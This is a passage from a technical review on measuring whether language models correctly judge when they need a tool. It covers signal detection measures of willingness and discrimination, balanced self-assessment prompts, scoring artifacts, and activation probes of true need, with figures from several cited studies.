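A model's *willingness* to call is how readily it uses a tool, whatever the task. Its *discrimination* is how well it separates tasks that need a tool from those that do not. In an invented example, a model faces 200 tasks, 100 of which need a tool, and a developer then tells it to call less. The last two rows show different ways it could halve its call rate.

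| | Calls on the 100 tasks that need a tool | Calls on the 100 that do not | Call rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the instruction | 84 | 50 | 67% | 67% |
| Less willing, same discrimination | 50 | 16 | 33% | 67% |
| Less willing, better discrimination | 60 | 6 | 33% | 77% |

In the middle row, the model makes 34 fewer unnecessary calls but also 34 fewer necessary ones, so it makes as many wrong decisions as before. It still looks better on other measures. Unnecessary calls fall by 68% and necessary ones by only 40%, and the share of calls that go to tasks needing a tool rises from 63% to 76%. On average, Sun and colleagues' models also reduced calls more on easy tasks than on hard ones, but that alone is not enough to show that they became better at telling which tasks need a tool.

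Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, gives each quantity its own measure. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply it to decisions about whether to act. *H* is the share of cases needing a call in which the model makes one, and *F* is the share of the other cases in which it makes one:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

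The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a higher *c* means the model calls less readily. In the example, *d′* is 0.99 both before the instruction and in the middle row, while *c* rises from −0.50 to 0.50. In the last row, *d′* is 1.81.

Two models can have nearly equal accuracy but need opposite corrections. Dong and colleagues found balanced accuracies of 0.65 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini on When2Call, a test in which only some requests warrant a tool call. Gemma rarely called a tool even when it should have, while Phi called one on most requests. An instruction to call less might help Phi but would probably make Gemma worse. Stronger models also differ in this way. On *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, GPT-5.5 and Claude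 Opus 4.7 had almost the same discrimination (1.78 and 1.73), but GPT-5.5 was considerably readier to act.

In another When2Call experiment, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), whose paper is also titled *To Call or Not to Call*, added one sentence telling six models to ask before acting when a request lacked necessary details. The table gives the share of requests on which each model made a call, before and after the addition. The call shares and *d′* are calculated from the published accuracies, assuming that every error was a missed or an unwarranted call.

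| Model | Calls when warranted | Calls when details are missing | Overall accuracy | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96% → 68% | 62% → 23% | 69.8% → 72.3% | 1.44 → 1.22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96% → 68% | 62% → 21% | 69.9% → 73.0% | 1.49 → 1.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 99% → 95% | 98% → 84% | 55.2% → 59.2% | 0.20 → 0.62 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99% → 58% | 94% → 41% | 57.1% → 58.7% | 0.83 → 0.44 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 92% → 62% | 65% → 28% | 66.0% → 66.1% | 0.99 → 0.87 |
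| Ministral-3-8B | 92% → 36% | 58% → 13% | 69.3% → 59.0% | 1.19 → 0.77 |

Overall accuracy rose for five of the six models, but discrimination improved only for Gemma-3-1B. Where accuracy rose without better discrimination, it was because the models had been calling too readily and now called less. The smaller falls in *d′* may not be real, since the measure assumes that the evidence for and against a call is equally spread out. In this test, a call is unwarranted when the user left something out, not when the model could answer alone, so the sentence might affect unnecessary searches or calculations differently. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern when models decide whether to refuse a request.

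Adding a vector to a model's activations can also change willingness alone. When Dong and colleagues did this to a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, its call rate on When2Call rose from 37% to 55%, but its accuracy fell by about three points. Across their experiments, such vectors changed willingness (*c*) without significantly changing discrimination (*d′*), whereas training models on correct decisions raised discrimination. Gong and colleagues' tool-call vector probably works similarly, since they applied it whether or not a task needed the tool.

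A yes-or-no question can also make a model look unwilling because the model prefers the word "No". Dong and colleagues asked models whether it was wise to use a particular tool in a physical situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Of the 21 models with a reliable estimate, 18 answered "yes" less often than they should have, and nearly all the models tested on five rephrasings remained too cautious. The researchers also reversed the question for 16 models, for example by asking "Is using the tool a mistake?" For four of them, most of the apparent caution was a preference for "No".

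The published When2Tool totals can't be used to calculate *d′* in the same way, because they count calls rather than the tasks in which a model made a call, and they group tasks by difficulty rather than by whether each model truly needed to make a call.

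## Using self-reports in an evaluation

Evaluators may want to base broad claims on self-reports alone, because asking a model about its knowledge gaps takes one short reply per question, while measuring true need takes repeated unaided attempts and a grader. The table shows three such claims and the evidence each requires.

| Claim | Evidence it requires | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
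| The model knows its limits | Reports that match the model's own true need under several equivalent wordings | Frequent requests for help on questions that look hard |
| The model will seek help when it needs it | Tool calls on questions with true need, under an ordinary task prompt | Reports, or calls that follow a report in the same conversation |
| Model A is more self-aware than model B | The same order under most wordings, with each model compared with its own true need | A difference in reported-need rates under one prompt |

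The third claim is harder to support because models differ in how often they need help. Qwen3-8B needed help on 14% of the arithmetic problems that Cheng and colleagues used, and Llama-3.2-3B needed it on 52%. If both models had reported a need on 30% of the problems, Qwen3-8B would have reported about twice its true need, and Llama-3.2-3B little more than half of its own.

### Measuring true need first

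The evaluator first runs each model without the tool, several times per question, and grades the answers. These grades determine which questions are labeled as showing a true need. Every later comparison depends on those labels, so the evaluator should choose the standard for need before seeing any reports. On TruthfulQA, as on arithmetic, more questions showed a true need when the models made more unaided attempts. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how much the answers vary, had much less effect, with an average share of 28.0% at the lowest setting and 28.4% at the highest.

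Graders make mistakes too. Wu and colleagues had three people check their AI judge's verdicts on 100 responses. The three agreed with 99.7%, 99.9% and 92.1% of the verdicts, but the third person's objections matched the few objections from the other two hardly more often than they would by chance. The researchers treat the exercise as a limited check.

The evaluation also needs questions that each model can answer without help and questions that it can't. Llama-3.2-3B and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model failed essentially all the problems that involved squaring a long number, so these problems could not show whether either model can tell when it needs a calculator.

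### Writing the self-assessment prompts

The evaluator then writes several questions with the same meaning. In half of them "yes" should report a need, and in the other half it should report no need:

| "Yes" means need | "Yes" means no need |
|---|---|
| Do you need a tool to answer this question correctly? | Can you answer this question correctly without a tool? |
| Would you have to use a tool to get this question right? | Would you get this question right without using a tool? |
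| Is a tool necessary for you to give a correct answer here? | Are you able to give a correct answer here without a tool? |

All six wordings set the same standard, a correct answer, and refer to the same kind of help. The "know" and "help" prompts do not, so opposite replies to them can both be sensible. People with no stake in the result should confirm that the wordings are equivalent.

With this balance, averaging a model's two column rates, the rates at which it reports needing help, removes most of the effect of any preference for the word "yes". Half the difference between the two rates gives the size of that effect.

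Evaluators should vary the required format separately from the wording. Wu and colleagues found that reported need depended heavily on which of their three prompts they used, and they attribute this to the prompting format. But their JSON prompt also mentions a tool and contains no question, so it differs from the help prompt in more than format. An evaluator could separate these effects by combining each of the six wordings with each of three formats: a single word, a JSON record and a choice between two lettered options. That makes 18 prompts per question, or 3,600 short replies from each model for 200 questions. The JSON field should have a neutral name such as `answer`, because a name like `needs_tool` would repeat the question in different words.

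### Scoring the replies

Some replies will neither clearly report a need nor clearly deny one. Wu and colleagues left out replies without an explicit yes or no. Leaving these replies out can distort a comparison between prompts if models hedge more under one prompt than another. Suppose that, of 100 replies, 36 report a need, 56 report none and 8 are unclear. Dropping the unclear replies gives a reported-need rate of 39%, but the rate could be anywhere from 36% to 44%, depending on how those 8 are counted. An evaluator should publish the number of unclear replies for each prompt, along with the lowest and highest possible rates.

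Each prompt also needs a repeat run, even with greedy decoding. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated some of their runs, at most 7% of the answers changed in three multiple-choice checks, but 49% changed in a check on financial tables.

### Collecting actions

Evaluators should measure tool calls in new conversations where the model sees the task and the tool but isn't asked whether it needs help. They should also word the task in several ways, since wording can change how often the model calls the tool. A separate ask-first condition, where the model says whether it needs help before starting the task, shows how much answering that question changes its calls. Cheng and colleagues warn that evaluations based on such answers may not match ordinary tool use. But if a product asks the model this question before every task, the ask-first condition matches its normal use.

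Modrzejewski and Radzikowski make four recommendations for benchmarks that compare models with and without tools:

1. For multiple-choice questions, compare the usual method of scoring the first token with scoring at a fixed answer line.
2. Test the same pairs of models under several wordings, and publish accuracy, the differences between models and call rates together.
3. Repeat the test with the tool's output already in the prompt.
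4. Publish how often models ran out of tokens or calls, how many calls the harness rejected or the model repeated, and which interface the models used.

If the instability disappears in the third test, the problem is in obtaining the tool's output, so the instability alone is not evidence about what the model knows.

### Two models that change places

In an invented example, two models answer 100 questions, and each actually needs a tool for 40 of them. The first prompt is "Do you need a tool to answer this question correctly?" The second is "Can you answer this question correctly without a tool?", so a "no" counts as reporting a need.

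| | Model A, first prompt | Model A, second prompt | Model B, first prompt | Model B, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports need, true need | 34 | 26 | 28 | 32 |
| Reports need, no true need | 16 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| **Reported-need rate** | **50%** | **30%** | **36%** | **44%** |
| MCC with true need | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Model A reports more need for help than model B under the first prompt and less under the second, so an evaluator who ran only one prompt would judge A or B more cautious depending on which prompt it was. Each model's reported need averages 40% across the two prompts, which matches its true need. The ranking reverses because "yes" means needing help under the first prompt and not needing it under the second. Under both prompts, A says "yes" ten percentage points too often and B says it four points too rarely.

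The MCC values do not support a ranking either, because they are close together and their order also reverses between the prompts. With 100 questions, a 14-point gap between two rates is only about two standard errors, so an evaluator would need several hundred questions to be confident that the reversal is real.

The reports do differ in stability. Suppose that, on the 40 questions with a true need, model A reports it under both prompts 24 times and model B does so 27 times:

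| Questions with true need on which the model reports it | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Under both prompts | 60% | 67.5% |
| On average | 75% | 75% |
| Under at least one prompt | 90% | 82.5% |

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes the same three measures for accuracy, because an average can hide answers that change between paraphrases. For self-reports, an evaluator also needs the corresponding figures for questions where the model doesn't need help. Otherwise, a model that always asks for help would score 100% on all three measures.

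### Giving results as ranges

The simplest way to publish the results is to give the lowest and highest values across the wordings, along with the number of wordings, because each extra wording is another chance for a reply to change. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compares answers to an original question with answers to up to five paraphrases, and the share of questions answered consistently fell with each added paraphrase. A flip rate that counts a change under any of ten wordings is therefore not comparable with one that covers only two.

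*AlienBench* (2026), a test of how original models' outputs are, uses two measures that are useful for comparing models. It compares a baseline prompt with five rewordings, measuring the rank correlation between the models' scores and the average change in a model's score. Either measure can mislead alone. For example, if a new wording lowered every model's reported need by 20 points, the rank correlation would still be 1. In the invented example, the rank correlation is −1 and the average change is 14 points, but with only two models the correlation must be 1 or −1 unless they tie.

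### When the scoring creates the instability

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the measured sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored five of the benchmarks both with fixed rules and with an AI judge that decides whether a reply means the same as the correct answer. For multiple-choice questions, the fixed rule compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options and doesn't use its written reply.

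On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2-9B ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates under the fixed rule, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation. The intended figure may be 0.017.)

The models' ranking also became more consistent across templates. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates. On the multiple-choice sets, the fixed rule covers only the four open models.

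| Benchmark | Fixed rules | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (multiple choice) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA (multiple choice) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond (multiple choice) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| MATH (written answers) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On MATH, where the fixed rules already recognise equivalent expressions, using an AI judge made almost no difference. The remedy is therefore a scorer that accepts every valid form of an answer, whether or not it is an AI judge. An AI judge also has its own prompt, and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines how rewording that prompt affects the results.

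These results still leave room for instability. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the correlation among the four open models was only 0.50 even with the judge. It reached 0.90 after the researchers added three commercial models, probably because strong models stay ahead of weak ones under almost any prompt. When people graded one model's answers on each benchmark, whether an answer was correct depended on the template for 27% of all questions and 48% of those in GPQA. A model's overall accuracy, or the rate at which it reports needing help, can stay nearly constant while its responses to individual questions change.

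Rigid scoring can also distort self-reports. An answer such as "I know the product family but not this part" is not a clear yes or no to the know prompt. The template in the JSON prompt, as Wu and colleagues print it, has a comma after the last value, which standard JSON forbids, so a strict parser would reject a reply that copied the template exactly.

The same objection may apply to scores that rely on the first token, such as the Yes-score that Li and colleagues used. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the start of the reply with those after a line reading "ANSWER:". Using the answer line reduced the differences between wordings in 36 of 45 graph comparisons, and the median spread fell from 0.25 to 0.05. It changed almost nothing on molecules and music.

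Still, scoring errors are much less likely with a plain yes-or-no reply than with an open answer. If a model writes "true" under one wording and "false" under another that means the same thing, a better parser won't remove the difference. Evaluators can check how many apparent flips are scoring errors by having people read those replies.

The objection is weaker still for tool calls, because the harness either ran a search or did not. A harness can fail to recognise a badly formatted call, so an evaluation should count rejected calls separately. But scoring cannot explain why Qwen3-8B called a program under four wordings of a molecule question and not under the fifth.

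### Reading need from activations

An evaluator with access to a model's internals can skip the self-assessment question. The evaluator records the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, and trains a probe on them to predict the model's true need for help. Three groups have built such probes, with varying success.

Wu and colleagues trained small neural networks on the activations in each model's last layer. They tested these networks on the 500 entity requests, 500 questions from real users and 314 search questions with short, known answers. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

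| Model | Entity requests | User questions | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.782 | 0.631 | 0.765 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.797 | 0.579 | 0.844 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.775 | 0.607 | 0.878 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.623 | 0.537 | 0.502 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.545 | 0.582 | 0.604 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.651 | 0.668 | 0.812 |

Mistral's value on entity requests and Gemma's two lower values cannot be distinguished from chance. The researchers did not search for the best layer, so better probes may be possible. For most models, the probes still predicted true need more accurately than the models' own reports did.

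Sun and colleagues got much higher AUROCs, from 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. They labelled each task by whether the model solved it without tools, trained a linear classifier on activations from all layers for 900 tasks, and tested it on 2,250 others. Their benchmark probably makes the need for tools easier to predict, since its tasks range from famous facts to invented entities. But the AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.96 within each level of difficulty, so the classifiers do more than separate easy tasks from hard ones. Each level mixes 15 kinds of task, and recognising the kind of task may explain some of the success within levels.

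Cheng and colleagues also used linear probes. On arithmetic, the probes' predictions correlated with true need at an MCC above 0.4 across many layers and token positions for most models. On TruthfulQA, far fewer positions reached that level. The difference remained in Llama-3.1-70B, where 86% of tested positions reached 0.4 on arithmetic and 40% on TruthfulQA. The researchers point out that a sum's length and operands show how difficult it is, while a factual question gives few such clues.

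### Acting on a probe

Better predictions of need matter most if they lead to better decisions. Cheng and colleagues let the probe control the harness, which forced a tool call when the probe predicted need and blocked the call otherwise. The table shows how often tool calls disagreed with true need on questions the probe had not seen. The last column, calculated from the full datasets, shows the rate of disagreement if the model never called a tool.

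| Model and dataset | Model decides | Probe decides | Never calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.58% | 9.42% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.49% | 19.92% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.83% | 14.75% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.66% | 15.85% | 27.9% |

The probe did better than either alternative in all four cases, but for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, removing the calculator would give most of the same improvement. Because the harness always follows the probe, the middle column is the probe's error rate. The experiment did not measure whether the answers improved.

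Sun and colleagues measured both tool calls and accuracy. When their probe determined whether each response opened by stating a need for a tool, models made 0.48 fewer calls per task, a 38% reduction, and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. A prompt telling models to use tools sparingly removed almost as many calls, 0.46 per task, but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. The probe was evidently much better than the prompt at selecting which calls to drop.

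Wu and colleagues' results are more mixed. Mistral's score rose from 0.70 to 0.79 when their probe decided which entity requests it should search. But Mistral never searched on its own, and searching every time would have scored 0.83. In a fairer comparison, with searches limited to at most 40% of entity requests, the probe raised Gemma's score from 0.67 to 0.71 and Llama's from 0.64 to 0.67. This comparison still gives the probe an advantage, because the probe ranks requests by predicted need, while the models' own calls count in the order they occurred until the limit is reached.

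On some tasks the probe made things worse:

| Model and task | Model decides: score (calls) | Probe decides: score (calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, word problems with large numbers | 0.51 (5%) | 0.43 (43%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, user questions | 0.57 (38%) | 0.50 (68%) |
| Mistral, search questions | 0.69 (81%) | 0.51 (47%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, multiplication | 1.00 (61%) | 0.91 (4%) |

In the first two rows, the probe added calls to a tool that did not help. Mistral scored 0.52 on the word problems without the calculator and 0.28 when required to use it, so even perfectly predicting need would not have justified a call. In the last two rows, the probe blocked calls that the model needed. Wu and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether a tool would help, but these were less reliable; a model's activations before a search contain no information about what the search will return.

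### Whether the model knows

Two of the groups conclude that models recognise internally that they need a tool but fail to act on it. Cheng and colleagues trained a second linear probe to predict whether the model would call the tool. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space. The two directions were almost perpendicular near the point where the model produces its next token. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine between them was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The model's need can therefore be read from its activations, but it seems to have little influence on whether the model calls the tool.

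Alternatively, a probe may pick up features of the question that predict failure, such as the length of a sum, without the model using them to assess itself. Cheng and colleagues showed that changing activations along the call direction changes behaviour, correcting between 66% and 100% of the mistaken decisions they tried it on. They did no such test for the need direction, because no output directly shows the model's assessment of its needs, and they acknowledge that their evidence for this direction is only correlational.

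Comparing the probe with a text-only classifier helps to separate the explanations. Wu and colleagues trained such a classifier on the questions, using the same labels as for the probe. For GPT-OSS-120B on entity requests, the probe led to a score of 0.78 with 351 searches, while the text classifier led to 0.71 with 348. This suggests that the activations contain information that the text classifier did not capture.

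Research on predicting whether an answer is correct gives reason for caution about probes, which may do no better than methods that use only the visible text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe of a partly written response had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier based on word frequencies, but a language model trained to read the same text also beat that classifier. The paper concludes that activations do not beat every reader of the visible text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten simple features of a finished answer predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. It also found that crude rules for labelling answers as correct can create an apparent signal that survives tests on new data. Both papers concern text the model has already written, whereas the need probes work before the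 answer begins, so they should be compared with predictions from the question text.

### Probes and rewording

A probe doesn't depend on how a self-assessment question is worded, but it still reads activations that depend on the task prompt. Changing one verb shifted Qwen3-8B's last-token activations from indicating a tool call to indicating a text reply. If a probe's predictions shifted in the same way, the probe would be sensitive to prompt wording, as self-reports are.

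No published study appears to have tested whether probes of true need still work when a question is reworded. Cheng and colleagues tested their probes on new questions, and Sun and colleagues also used new environments within the same category, but neither tested different wordings of the same question. The closest result is in *Structured but Silent* (2026), where probes predict what kind of capability a query requires. On 220 queries with misleading surface cues, probes of Llama-3.1-8B beat a classifier based on word counts by 12 to 23 points, depending on the aspect of capability, which is evidence that the probes pick up more than individual words. But the queries are not paraphrases of one another, and the labels describe what a query requires rather than whether a particular model could answer it.

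Anyone who already has a probe could test this directly with little extra work. They would train it under one wording and apply it to the same held-out questions under five others. The AUROC under each wording would show whether the probe still ranks the questions well, and the flip rate at a fixed threshold would show how often its decisions change. Both measures are needed because a uniform shift in the predictions can change decisions without changing the AUROC.

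Probes also require separate labels for each model, because models differ in when they actually need help, and an updated model may require new labels. Training a probe also requires access to the model's activations, which outside evaluators rarely have for commercial models. Wu and colleagues therefore trained no probe for GPT-5.5, the strongest model in their study.

### Where self-reports are still useful

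An outside evaluator can measure a closed model's true need and tool calls by running the model, as Wu and colleagues did with GPT-5.5. Self-reports are the most direct evidence such an evaluator has of how the model assesses itself, and comparing them across paraphrased prompts and repeat runs shows how far to trust them.

Self-reports are also useful for choosing which answers to grade. Having people grade unaided attempts is expensive, so an evaluator could first collect reports under several wordings and then grade mainly the questions where the reports disagree. The sample should also include some questions with steady reports, since a model can be consistently wrong. Llama-3.1-8B reported no need on all 817 TruthfulQA questions, so selecting only questions with conflicting reports would have left all of them ungraded.

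Sometimes the report itself is the behaviour that matters. A person who asks a chatbot whether it knows enough about a medicine may decide from the reply whether to look elsewhere. If "Do you know this?" and "Should I check this?" lead the model to give conflicting advice about the same question, the person may be misled even if the model would have chosen correctly whether to search.
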